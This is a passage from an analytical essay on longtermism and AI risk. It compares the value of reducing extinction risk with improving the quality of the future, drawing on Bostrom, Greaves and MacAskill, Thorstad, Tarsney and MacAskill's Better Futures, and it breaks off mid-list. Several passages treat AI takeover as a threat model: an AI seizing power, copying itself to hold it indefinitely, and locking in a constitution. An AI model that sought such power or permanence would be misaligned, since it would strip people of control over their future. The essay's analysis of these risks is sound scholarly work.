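These results assume that people discount at a constant rate, but many discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer whose reluctance to enter cold water would imply a discount rate of about 50% a minute. A planner with similar preferences could keep setting launch dates and postponing each one when it arrived. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer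 or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

### The Paradox of Doom

The chance of extinction reduces the expected value of future benefits, so people who come to think extinction is more likely should discount those benefits more. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this weakens the motive to prevent extinction. They suggest it helps explain why humanity spends so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters.

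In their model, humanity has a constant chance M of dying out each year, and each person has a constant yearly chance m of an ordinary death, whatever their age. Nobody has any other reason to discount. A selfish person then discounts at roughly M + m, because extinction and ordinary death are equally bad for them. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can regard births as making up for ordinary deaths, though not for extinction. If the family stays the same size, that person discounts only at M.

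If such a person's estimate of M rises from 1% to 2% a year, the weight they give to a benefit 50 years away falls from 61% to 37%. This discount comes only from uncertainty about when humanity will end. If everyone knew the exact date, they would have no extra reason under the model to discount the years before it.

Growiec and Prettner's equations describe how people value the future at a given level of risk, but include no choice to reduce that risk. In their text, Growiec and Prettner make one exception, for measures that people believe will work. To test how large that exception is, suppose each year that humanity survives is worth 1. With a constant yearly extinction risk M, humanity lasts 1/M years on average, and reducing the risk is worth the number of expected years it adds.

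| What people could buy | Value if the risk is 1% a year | Value if the risk is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit of 1 in 50 years | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Half the risk for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the risk forever | 100 | 50 |
| A permanent cut in the risk to 0.1% | 900 | 950 |

The paradox holds for the benefit in 50 years, such as a new railway or a cure that takes decades to develop, but not for halving the risk for a single year. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but saves a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

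Halving the risk forever adds less value when the risk is higher, as Growiec and Prettner would predict. But in both cases it doubles humanity's expected future, so people should be willing to give up as much as half of each year's welfare for it. When people can remove nearly all of the danger, the paradox reverses, and a higher risk strengthens the motive to act. This is also true for selfish people. With an ordinary yearly death rate of 2.5%, ending a 1% yearly extinction risk adds 11 years to life expectancy, and ending a 2% risk adds 18.

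So the paradox depends on what alignment research can achieve. If it could permanently remove the danger from AI, and other dangers were small, people who became more worried about AI should be willing to spend more on the research. If each solved problem were followed by another just as dangerous, greater worry would be a weaker reason to spend, and could even be a reason to enjoy the present.

Growiec and Prettner also argue that acknowledging extinction risk could be counterproductive, because it makes people more impatient. They derive that impatience from the model and offer no evidence that people who fear extinction behave this way. People who think the risk is zero have no reason to sacrifice anything to reduce it, so persuading them that it is real can hardly make them less willing to do so. The argument applies better to people who already accept the danger and doubt that anyone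 can do much about it. Growiec and Prettner suggest showing these people that a particular measure would work, such as a pause in developing dangerous capabilities or a promising line of safety research.

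## How much the size and length of the future add to the stakes

People who take the impersonal view and reject pure time preference must count welfare in the distant future at full value, and there could be an enormous amount of it. In 1984, Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Counted in deaths, the second war is only about 1% worse. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild within a few centuries and have descendants for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists other losses that only the second war would bring, such as the end of every culture and of all art and science. These losses can matter even to someone who sees no value in adding more lives.

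### An argument for speed that became an argument for safety

The best-known case for putting risk first, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts with an estimate of lost opportunity, the number of lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Each century of delay would therefore mean the loss of about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If people instead built computers around the stars and ran simulated minds on them, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

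Bostrom writes that this looks like a reason for the "greatest possible urgency" in developing technology. He then compares the cost of settling space late with the cost of never settling it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose a settled future would last one billion, with every year equally good:

- a delay of D years loses D/1,000,000,000 of the future's value;
- cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of that value;
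- the two are equal when D is 10 million years.

Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by "over 10 million years", since the future could last more than a billion years. Nobody could realistically speed up or slow down technology by more than a few decades, so by this estimate almost any effect on the risk outweighs any effect on the timing. He concludes that people who want to maximize total welfare should put all their effort into safety.

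In this argument, safety is valuable because of the future it protects. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom's paper of that name used the phrase for the opportunity lost through delay, but writers who now use it to argue for longtermism usually mean the loss from extinction or a flawed future.

The paper also contains an early version of the person-affecting case that Bostrom developed in 2026. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy a settled universe, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom compares the scale of this loss to that of world poverty and disease, and calls reducing the risk very important but not completely dominating. If some people now alive might live long enough, reaching that future quickly would matter as well as reaching it safely.

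### The Maxipok rule

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) proposed Maxipok, the rule that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive because altruists can follow it without working out how good each possible future would be.

Maxipok works well only if futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. Bostrom thought they might, because extinction is all or nothing and because many reasonably good civilizations might improve until they were close to the best possible. He accepted that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if futures varied smoothly from bad to good. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok mainly on the ground that futures do vary in this way.

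### From a large future to a spending decision

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply the argument to money. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, which can begin as little as 100 years from now, are the most important feature of what people do today. They make this precise with two claims about the most important decisions people now face: every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

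In "The Case for Strong Longtermism," Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use malaria nets as their benchmark for near-term good. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with three ways of protecting the future, using three estimates of how many people are still to come. The lowest, 10¹⁴, equals ten billion lives a century for a million years on Earth. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable estimate is at least that high, because even a small chance of a vast population greatly raises the expected number. A 0.01% chance of settling the whole Milky Way, for example, would add 10³² lives.

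| Lives saved by $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, or one in a trillion for every $100. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for figures like these. But even if the reduction were 4,000 times smaller, AI spending would match malaria nets in expected lives saved per dollar on the lowest estimate of future lives. On that estimate, spending on asteroids or pandemics saves fewer lives per dollar than nets, so without space settlement or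 digital minds, the argument depends on AI.

The AI case also differs from the other two because an AI that seized power might settle other star systems itself and fill them with digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill still count such a takeover as a possible catastrophe. The AI could copy itself and hold power for as long as civilization lasted, and its goals would largely determine how well anyone's life went.

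Their conclusion is about how to spend the next dollar. They are not sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on protecting the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism.

### Why constant danger shrinks the stakes

The table multiplies a small cut in risk by the whole expected future. Thorstad objects that anyone who thinks this century is very dangerous should ask how dangerous later centuries will be. If they are just as dangerous, humanity will probably not last long, so saving it now protects much less.

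In his simplest model, each century has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards:

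- the chance of extinction this century falls by f × r;
- each time extinction is avoided, humanity gets this century, worth v, and an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r;
- the gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. When r is 20%, removing all of this century's risk avoids a one-in-five chance of losing five centuries (this one and the four expected to follow), which is worth one century. When r is 2%, it avoids a one-in-fifty chance of losing fifty centuries, which is also worth one century. For the same reason, halving extinction risk for one year was worth half a year at both risk levels used earlier to test the Paradox of Doom.

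Cutting risk by one percentage point is worth less when the danger is greater. By Thorstad's estimate, a cut from 20% to 19% is worth five years of civilization, and a cut from 2% to 1% is worth fifty. Bostrom valued a one-point cut at over ten million years. The two could agree on every moral question and still differ by a factor of two million, because Bostrom assumes that humanity will be safe once it has survived the present danger.

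Greaves and MacAskill make a similar assumption. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary of their paper, their lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴, comes from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about one in a million per century to give that chance. At a constant 20% per century, $100 spent on AI safety would save only 0.05 lives instead of 100, and 0.05 is about twice what the same money would save through malaria nets. In another paper, according to a forum summary, Thorstad argues that leading models leave out morally relevant factors and so overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

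Even so, a fraction of a century's value can be large, because v covers everyone who lives during that century. Suppose AI accounts for half of the 20% risk, and $1 billion removes 1% of AI's share, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. The gain is then 0.5% of a century of ten billion lives, or 50 million lives. That is five lives per $100, 200 times as many as the nets save. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be very valuable, and that the benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some of the work, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

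He also tests whether a growing future would restore that claim. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if every century is equally good. It is worth half a century if value grows linearly, 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction. At a 0.2% risk, cubic growth makes the same action worth 75 million centuries. Growth therefore adds most to the value of reducing risk for people who already expect humanity to survive.

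Reducing the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth forever is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths forever is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now would have such lasting effects.

### If later centuries are safer

Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. Thorstad finds this view the best way to defend both the claim that present risk is high and the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

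He supposes that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, after which the risk drops to a much lower level, r′. A safe future is then worth v(1 − r′)/r′, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − r′)/r′.

The first term is what people gain during the dangerous period, which is never worth more than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of being safe. If the danger is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing all of this century's danger is worth 0.2 + 0.2 × 9,999, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk were the same in every century, removing this century's danger would be worth only one century.

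The next table shows the value, in centuries, of removing only a tenth of this century's 20% risk. The first column follows from the formula and the others are Thorstad's.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and they can expect a long life afterward, protection is worth almost any sacrifice. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

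If the dangerous period is short, greater pessimism about present risk again makes safety work more valuable. If only this century is dangerous, doubling its risk doubles the value of removing a given fraction of it. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous later centuries will be.

### The case for risk first needs some optimism about AI

The constant-risk model leaves out step risk, which humanity faces only once. Much of the danger from superintelligence may be of this kind, arising when humanity builds and launches the first such system. If so, the risk falls after a successful launch even if nothing else improves. But this alone adds little to the stakes. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk and all other dangers amount to 5% a century afterwards. Removing the launch risk then avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 20 centuries, an expected gain of four centuries. For the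 gain to approach 2,000 centuries, nearly all the other dangers must also end.

Aligned superintelligence is a leading candidate for making the future safer. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes a 2022 comment in which Carl Shulman lists reasons to expect later safety, including that aligned AI could block misaligned AI and many other threats, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Thorstad also mentions Bostrom's related idea that AI could put civilization under a single authority able to manage every existential risk.

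Many people who want to put AI risk first therefore have to accept part of the opportunity framing, namely that a successful launch would make civilization extraordinarily stable. Otherwise, a catastrophe this century would destroy only a short and dangerous future.

The belief that makes an AI catastrophe so bad also favors eventually launching a superintelligence over never building one, and a long wait over a quick launch. Suppose the risk from other dangers stays at 5% a century forever unless an aligned superintelligence cuts it to 0.01%. If humanity never builds one, it can expect 19 more centuries. If it launches one with a 20% risk of catastrophe, it can expect about 8,000. Even a launch with a 99% risk would give 100 centuries on average, more than under a permanent ban. A delay is much easier to justify than a ban. Waiting a century carries a 5% chance of losing everything, so it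 is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk from 20% to below about 16%.

A supporter of a permanent ban can answer that humanity might become safe without superintelligence. Shulman's list also includes cheap, widespread detection of dangerous microbes and local production that could regrow after a disaster, neither of which obviously requires superintelligence. If narrower tools like those Aguirre favors could lower the risk far enough, humanity could have a long future without launching superintelligence.

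### Reasons to doubt the safer centuries

A later risk of 0.01% is a demanding requirement. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes such as asteroids at one in 10,000, or 0.01%. If natural risk stays at that level, reducing the total to 0.01% means eliminating nearly all the risk that people create.

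Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting a large fall in risk and finds none sufficient. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but say little about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. Thorstad's example is greater unity. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many citizens to protect as either country, and less than seven times the reason to act. Aschenbrenner's economic argument, that richer societies will buy more safety, assumes that consumption causes the danger, but most of it seems to come from new technology.

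The third reason is space settlement, which would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, but humanity would need millennia to build them, so the time of perils would still be long.

Tarsney observes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us now. Even if humanity deals with engineered diseases and misaligned AI, it may invent something worse.

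Thorstad leaves the argument from AI out of his paper because it raises more questions than he has space for, which is a large omission for anyone interested in alignment. In a forum discussion, he expressed doubts about superintelligence itself, arguing that AI would have to keep improving at an accelerating pace for a long time to reach it. If the acceleration ended early, the result might resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break with the past. However, a weaker AI would be less able either to seize the world or to protect it.

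Even if superintelligence arrives and works, an AI police force strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also prevent every rebellion. Greaves and MacAskill list an authoritarian leader with such a force among the outcomes they fear most. The formula assumes that each safe century is as good as this one. If achieving safety made each century only a tenth as good, the 2,000 would fall to about 200.

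The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody should be very confident either way. Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after this century, removing this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries. That chance would have to be below one in 2,000 to add less than one century. Thorstad's objections give good reasons to doubt a quick and lasting fall in risk, but they hardly justify odds that low, particularly since he does not assess what AI might do.

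### How quickly the effects of present choices fade

What people do now may eventually stop affecting civilization, even if civilization lasts. Tarsney models this with a philanthropist who has $1 million. The philanthropist could spend it on health in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk, which would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilization still exists in the year 3022.

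To estimate the size of this effect, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by two in 100 trillion. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic but uses it to make the test hard. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply an effect 500,000 times larger, although they cover only the coming century.

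After 3022, what Tarsney calls nullifying events can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to replace it. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The grant's value is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by the total value of civilization over all later years, with each year weighted by e^(−rt).

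The answer depends heavily on whether people settle space. In one version of the model, they start settling space in 3022, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and average 300 million people per star. Spending on existential risk then beats spending on health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If people stay on Earth with roughly today's population, r must be below 0.000000012 a year for the same to hold, or about one event every 80 million years.

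Space makes such a difference because the volume people can reach grows with the cube of time. If r falls from one in 10,000 a year to one in 100,000, the grant's value rises from about 3 times that of the health spending to about 33,000 times. Nearly all of that value arrives within about the first million years, so Tarsney suggests that longtermists may need to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

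The Earth-bound version of the case can still hold under more generous assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much welfare as today, r could be as high as 0.6% a year. So the case does not strictly require space settlement, but without it the case depends heavily on how much a given amount of spending raises the chance of survival, and nobody has good evidence for that figure.

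Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the main assumptions. He gives space settlement only a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as one in a million a year. The grant is still worth at least 47 times the health spending. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers fill space with simulated minds, at about 10²⁵ per star, raises the multiple to roughly 160 billion.

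Nearly all of that last figure comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a trillion, and even if those assumptions hold, the money has only a two-in-100-trillion chance of making the difference. Tarsney concludes that, for people who simply maximize expected value, longtermism passes his test, but that its advantage could depend on probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. The relevant probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more for someone who expects space settlement and a stable civilization and thinks $1 million can cut the risk by one in ten million.

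## Whether to improve the odds of survival or the quality of the future

Arguments about the size of the future mostly concern whether civilization survives and for how long, and they treat one safe century as about as good as another. But a civilization could last a billion years and waste most of them. In the Forethought essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this waste is probably a bigger loss than extinction and similar catastrophes. He thinks improving the quality of the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival. If he is right, alignment should aim to make the future better as well as to prevent an AI takeover.

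### How much is lost each way

MacAskill and Trammell (2025) set out the model behind this claim in a supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. They approximate the value of the future as S × F.

S, or Surviving, is the probability that no event this century locks humanity into a future of almost no value. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that, as a share of the value of a "best feasible future", one so good that there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of a better one. A future has almost no value if it is worth less than 0.1% of a best feasible future.

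The model gives the amount at stake in each problem:

- removing all risk of catastrophe raises the value of the future from S × F to F, a gain of F(1 − S);
- making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one raises it from S × F to S, a gain of S(1 − F).

The second gain divided by the first is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)].

In an example that MacAskill says is close to his own view, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if it survives is worth 10% as much as a best feasible future. Removing the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the value of a best feasible future, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of those futures from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole 20% risk. A pessimist about AI who is hopeful about what survivors would build might put the chance of survival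 at 10% and the value of the future after survival at 50%. On those numbers, removing the risk would gain nine times as much as perfecting the future.

The next table gives the gain from solving each problem completely, as a share of a best feasible future. The middle three pairs of estimates come from the supplement. (In its own table, the last row gives the gains from solving the whole of each problem and the others give the gains from solving 1% of it. The ratios are correct.)

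| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. So even someone who expects a 90% chance of catastrophe and shares MacAskill's view that F is about 10% should think the two problems equally large. Survival is the larger problem only for people who are very worried about catastrophe, quite hopeful about what would follow, or both.

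These ratios also depend on how good people imagine the best future to be. Someone who decides that it would be ten times better than they had thought must lower F from 10% to 1%. The ratio then rises from 36 to 396, although nothing about the likely future has changed. What counts as survival can change too. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to size, a happy and peaceful civilization that never leaves the solar system falls far below the 0.1% line and counts as a failure to survive. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, admits in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) that there may be a "missing mood" in measuring the future this way. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than today's world and contain real joy.

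### Which worlds get saved

MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than the model implies, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future after a prevented catastrophe would be worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best. Removing all the risk therefore gains 0.38% instead of 2%, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

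They admit that the correlation could go in the opposite direction. If clever software can get far more out of existing computers than anyone does now, AI might become dangerous very suddenly, but a good future could also produce more value with the same computers. They think the first effect is stronger but call this debatable, and nobody has data on either effect.

Another civilization might also replace ours. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if only humans died out. They see about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilization from Earth did. Both possibilities reduce the long-run loss from a pandemic that kills everyone, but they reduce the loss from an AI takeover much less, because a worthless AI civilization could spread into the space that others would have used. This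 argument therefore weakens the case for preventing takeover less than the case for any other work on survival.

### Neglect and tractability

The value of extra spending on a problem depends on how neglected the problem is, as well as how large. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival. Most people don't want to die, so spending on survival will probably rise as the dangers become obvious. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk that everyone in the country dies. But hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant star systems are put to good use.

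In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, some users doubted this use of the value of a statistical life. Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Toby Tremlett, the host, thought the figure was only a yardstick for choosing between ordinary projects. If they are right, survival may stay more neglected than MacAskill expects, and the gap between the two problems is smaller.

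MacAskill and Trammell also guess that quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two guesses roughly cancel out. A company can do alignment research, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment, without anyone's permission. Rights for AI systems or rules for settling space would need regulation, often across countries, and some people would oppose them out of self-interest. New fields are also slow to produce results. MacAskill and Trammell say the case for working on quality is stronger if human-level AI is at least three years away. If AI is one or two years from building its next generation without human help, as Amodei wrote in 2026, much of this work could come too late.

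Their main reason for hope is that alignment research once looked just as unpromising. A decade ago, people who wanted to help prevent AI takeover had almost no organizations to work for or donate to. MacAskill doubted then that anyone could make progress, and now says he was wrong.

MacAskill and Trammell's guesses support a somewhat stronger conclusion than the one they draw. They put the scale of the quality problem at around 100 times that of survival. If neglect and tractability cancel, an extra dollar spent on quality should do about 100 times as much good as one spent on survival. Even the least favorable combination of their guesses makes it ten times as good. Yet they conclude only that the two kinds of work are at least "in the same ballpark". MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and they describe it as their least certain number, so that guess could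 easily be wrong by another factor of ten or more.

### An action that reduces risk and makes things worse

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, only S counts. MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare any action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the action changes expected value by

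(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second comes from trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing a catastrophe. Under Maxipok, people should maximize only the first term.

In their example, terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so this century. A strong world government would cut the chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% worse at all later times. If an unharmed future is worth 100, the two terms are:

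- (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, from the lower risk;
- 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, from the worse future.

The government lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95, but Maxipok recommends it.

The example works because the danger is small and ends within a century. If the risk were above 5%, the government would be the better choice. The same would probably be true if terrorists posed a 1% risk in every later century too, because by Thorstad's formula civilization would then last only about 99 more centuries on average. Ending the danger for good could make that future many times longer, with a 5% loss of quality. Maxipok is therefore least reliable for people who already think the future is fairly safe.

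### Whether futures come in two clusters

Maxipok relies on a sharp split between very good and very bad futures, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. In their version, no action can produce a future outside these two clusters, so we can gain little except by moving probability from the bad cluster to the good one. Dichotomy seems doubtful at first, because an immortal dictator with total control could make the future anything from ideal to terrible, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defenses of it.

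One is Bostrom's suggestion that reasonably good civilizations would drift toward the best possible future, much as objects that come near enough to a planet fall into its orbit. This could happen if people find out what is good and act on it. Diminishing returns from spending on oneself are a reason to expect rich people to act on it. Suppose someone's satisfaction from spending x on themselves is log x, and they gain 0.01 for each unit they spend on doing good. They will spend on themselves until the next unit adds less than 0.01, which happens at x = 100, and spend the rest on doing good. The rest is half of a fortune of 200 and 99.99% of a fortune of a million. In a very rich future, almost all resources could therefore go to doing good even if people had only a weak wish to do it.

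But people's boundless desires need not be moral. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. If many people each want to be the richest, they can compete without limit even though each would stop after winning. People who want to do good may be mistaken about what is good, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments might change their mind could also avoid hearing them.

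Another defense is that there may be an upper limit on value. If the limit is low, most civilizations that survive will come close to it. Many people's intuitions support this. In MacAskill and Assadi's "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live free and happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. To MacAskill and Assadi, no possible future seems so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than this utopia for certain. At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said that even a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, seemed a bad trade. Someone who valued utopias in proportion to their size would have to take it, because its expected value is twice as high.

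A low limit would reverse MacAskill's ranking. If F were 0.9 and S were 0.8, survival would be more than twice as large a problem as the quality of the future.

One objection is that the limit on value has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, yet high enough that today's world is still far from it. Another is that the value of an action would depend on what exists elsewhere. If W utopias together are worth 100 × W/(W + 1), for example, their value can never reach 100. In an otherwise empty universe, the first utopia adds 50 and the second adds about 17. If aliens have already built a million of them, our first and second add almost exactly the same amount, and humanity should behave as if there were no limit. It is strange that the best way to spend money on AI should depend on whether distant aliens are happy. And if suffering has no matching limit, futures worse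 than extinction would weigh so heavily that survival might not be worth securing.

MacAskill does not have a theory he is happy with. He told the symposium that views with diminishing value are "also really problematic" and described the whole subject as a mess. Andreas Mogensen, another participant, noted that a limit on value could still be far above anything people would achieve by default. In that case, survival alone would not achieve most of the possible value.

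The remaining defense is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than all others that only they matter. If some arrangement of matter produced a thousand times as much value as ordinary good lives, a future that didn't aim for it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't support this defense, because the value of the future depends on how people are likely to use resources. Companies make cars even though nearly all possible arrangements aren't cars.

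The evidence about human experience is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests a few experiences could be far better than the rest. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests pleasure works the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade. The three days would be the better choice if that experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as those best moments. Most people probably wouldn't choose the three days, though they may be unable to imagine what they are turning down.

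They think two further objections apply to all three defenses. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If the people who use them best end up with 30% of the stars, the future may be worth about 30% of the best possible, as long as the other groups cause no harm. Raising that share from 30% to 31% would be enormously valuable, but it would not prevent an existential catastrophe. This objection is weaker if value has a low upper limit, since 30% of the stars might then be plenty.

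The other objection is that someone who is only half convinced that futures come in two clusters should still give half their probability to futures in between. A defender of Maxipok can reply that far more is at stake if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better, so that possibility should dominate. But then a theory on which they are 100,000 times better should dominate even more, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. This reasoning can be repeated forever, and it ends up favoring whichever theory has the highest stakes.

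The point about divided resources is more damaging to Maxipok because it could hold even if one of the three defenses were correct. But it depends on no single group taking everything. If one AI system or one government seized control of the whole future, people with the best values would hold either everything or nothing, and the outcomes would be closer to two clusters. Maxipok is therefore a better guide for someone who expects a single winner whose aims are either excellent or useless.

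### What could last

Trajectory changes matter on this scale only if they last. A treaty or moral reform that lasts less than 500 years adds almost nothing to a future of a billion years. Someone who thinks all such changes fade might want to keep Maxipok, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that this reasoning supports a different rule, maximizing the chance that some civilization from Earth survives. An AI that killed everyone could still run such a civilization, so people who followed this rule would have no reason to work on alignment.

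MacAskill and Assadi expect some changes to last because of lock-in, which happens when civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In one of their scenarios, rulers give an AI the job of enforcing a constitution. Human officials die and their successors drift from the original aims, but an AI can keep exact copies of itself in many places and check them against the original. In the other scenario, groups divide up the stars. The distances are so great that a defender might hold a star system against a much richer attacker, so the first division of territory could be permanent.

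Earlier and less dramatic events could determine who is able to lock in the long-term future. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire human-level AI during the second period.

MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction at the symposium was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. He also noted that extinction is permanent by its nature, while new values and institutions last only if something holds them in place. Lock-in can be fairly unlikely and still fit MacAskill's claim, because he puts the chance of passing a point of no return for all intelligent life at only 1% to 5%. He is comparing lock-in with extinction, not with an AI takeover, which might itself be the most likely form of lock-in.

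### What alignment work would include

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, members debated whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. The organizers took "we" to mean intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. MacAskill pointed out that most alignment work would then count as improving the future, even when its aim is to stop an AI from killing everyone. He suggested separating four aims:

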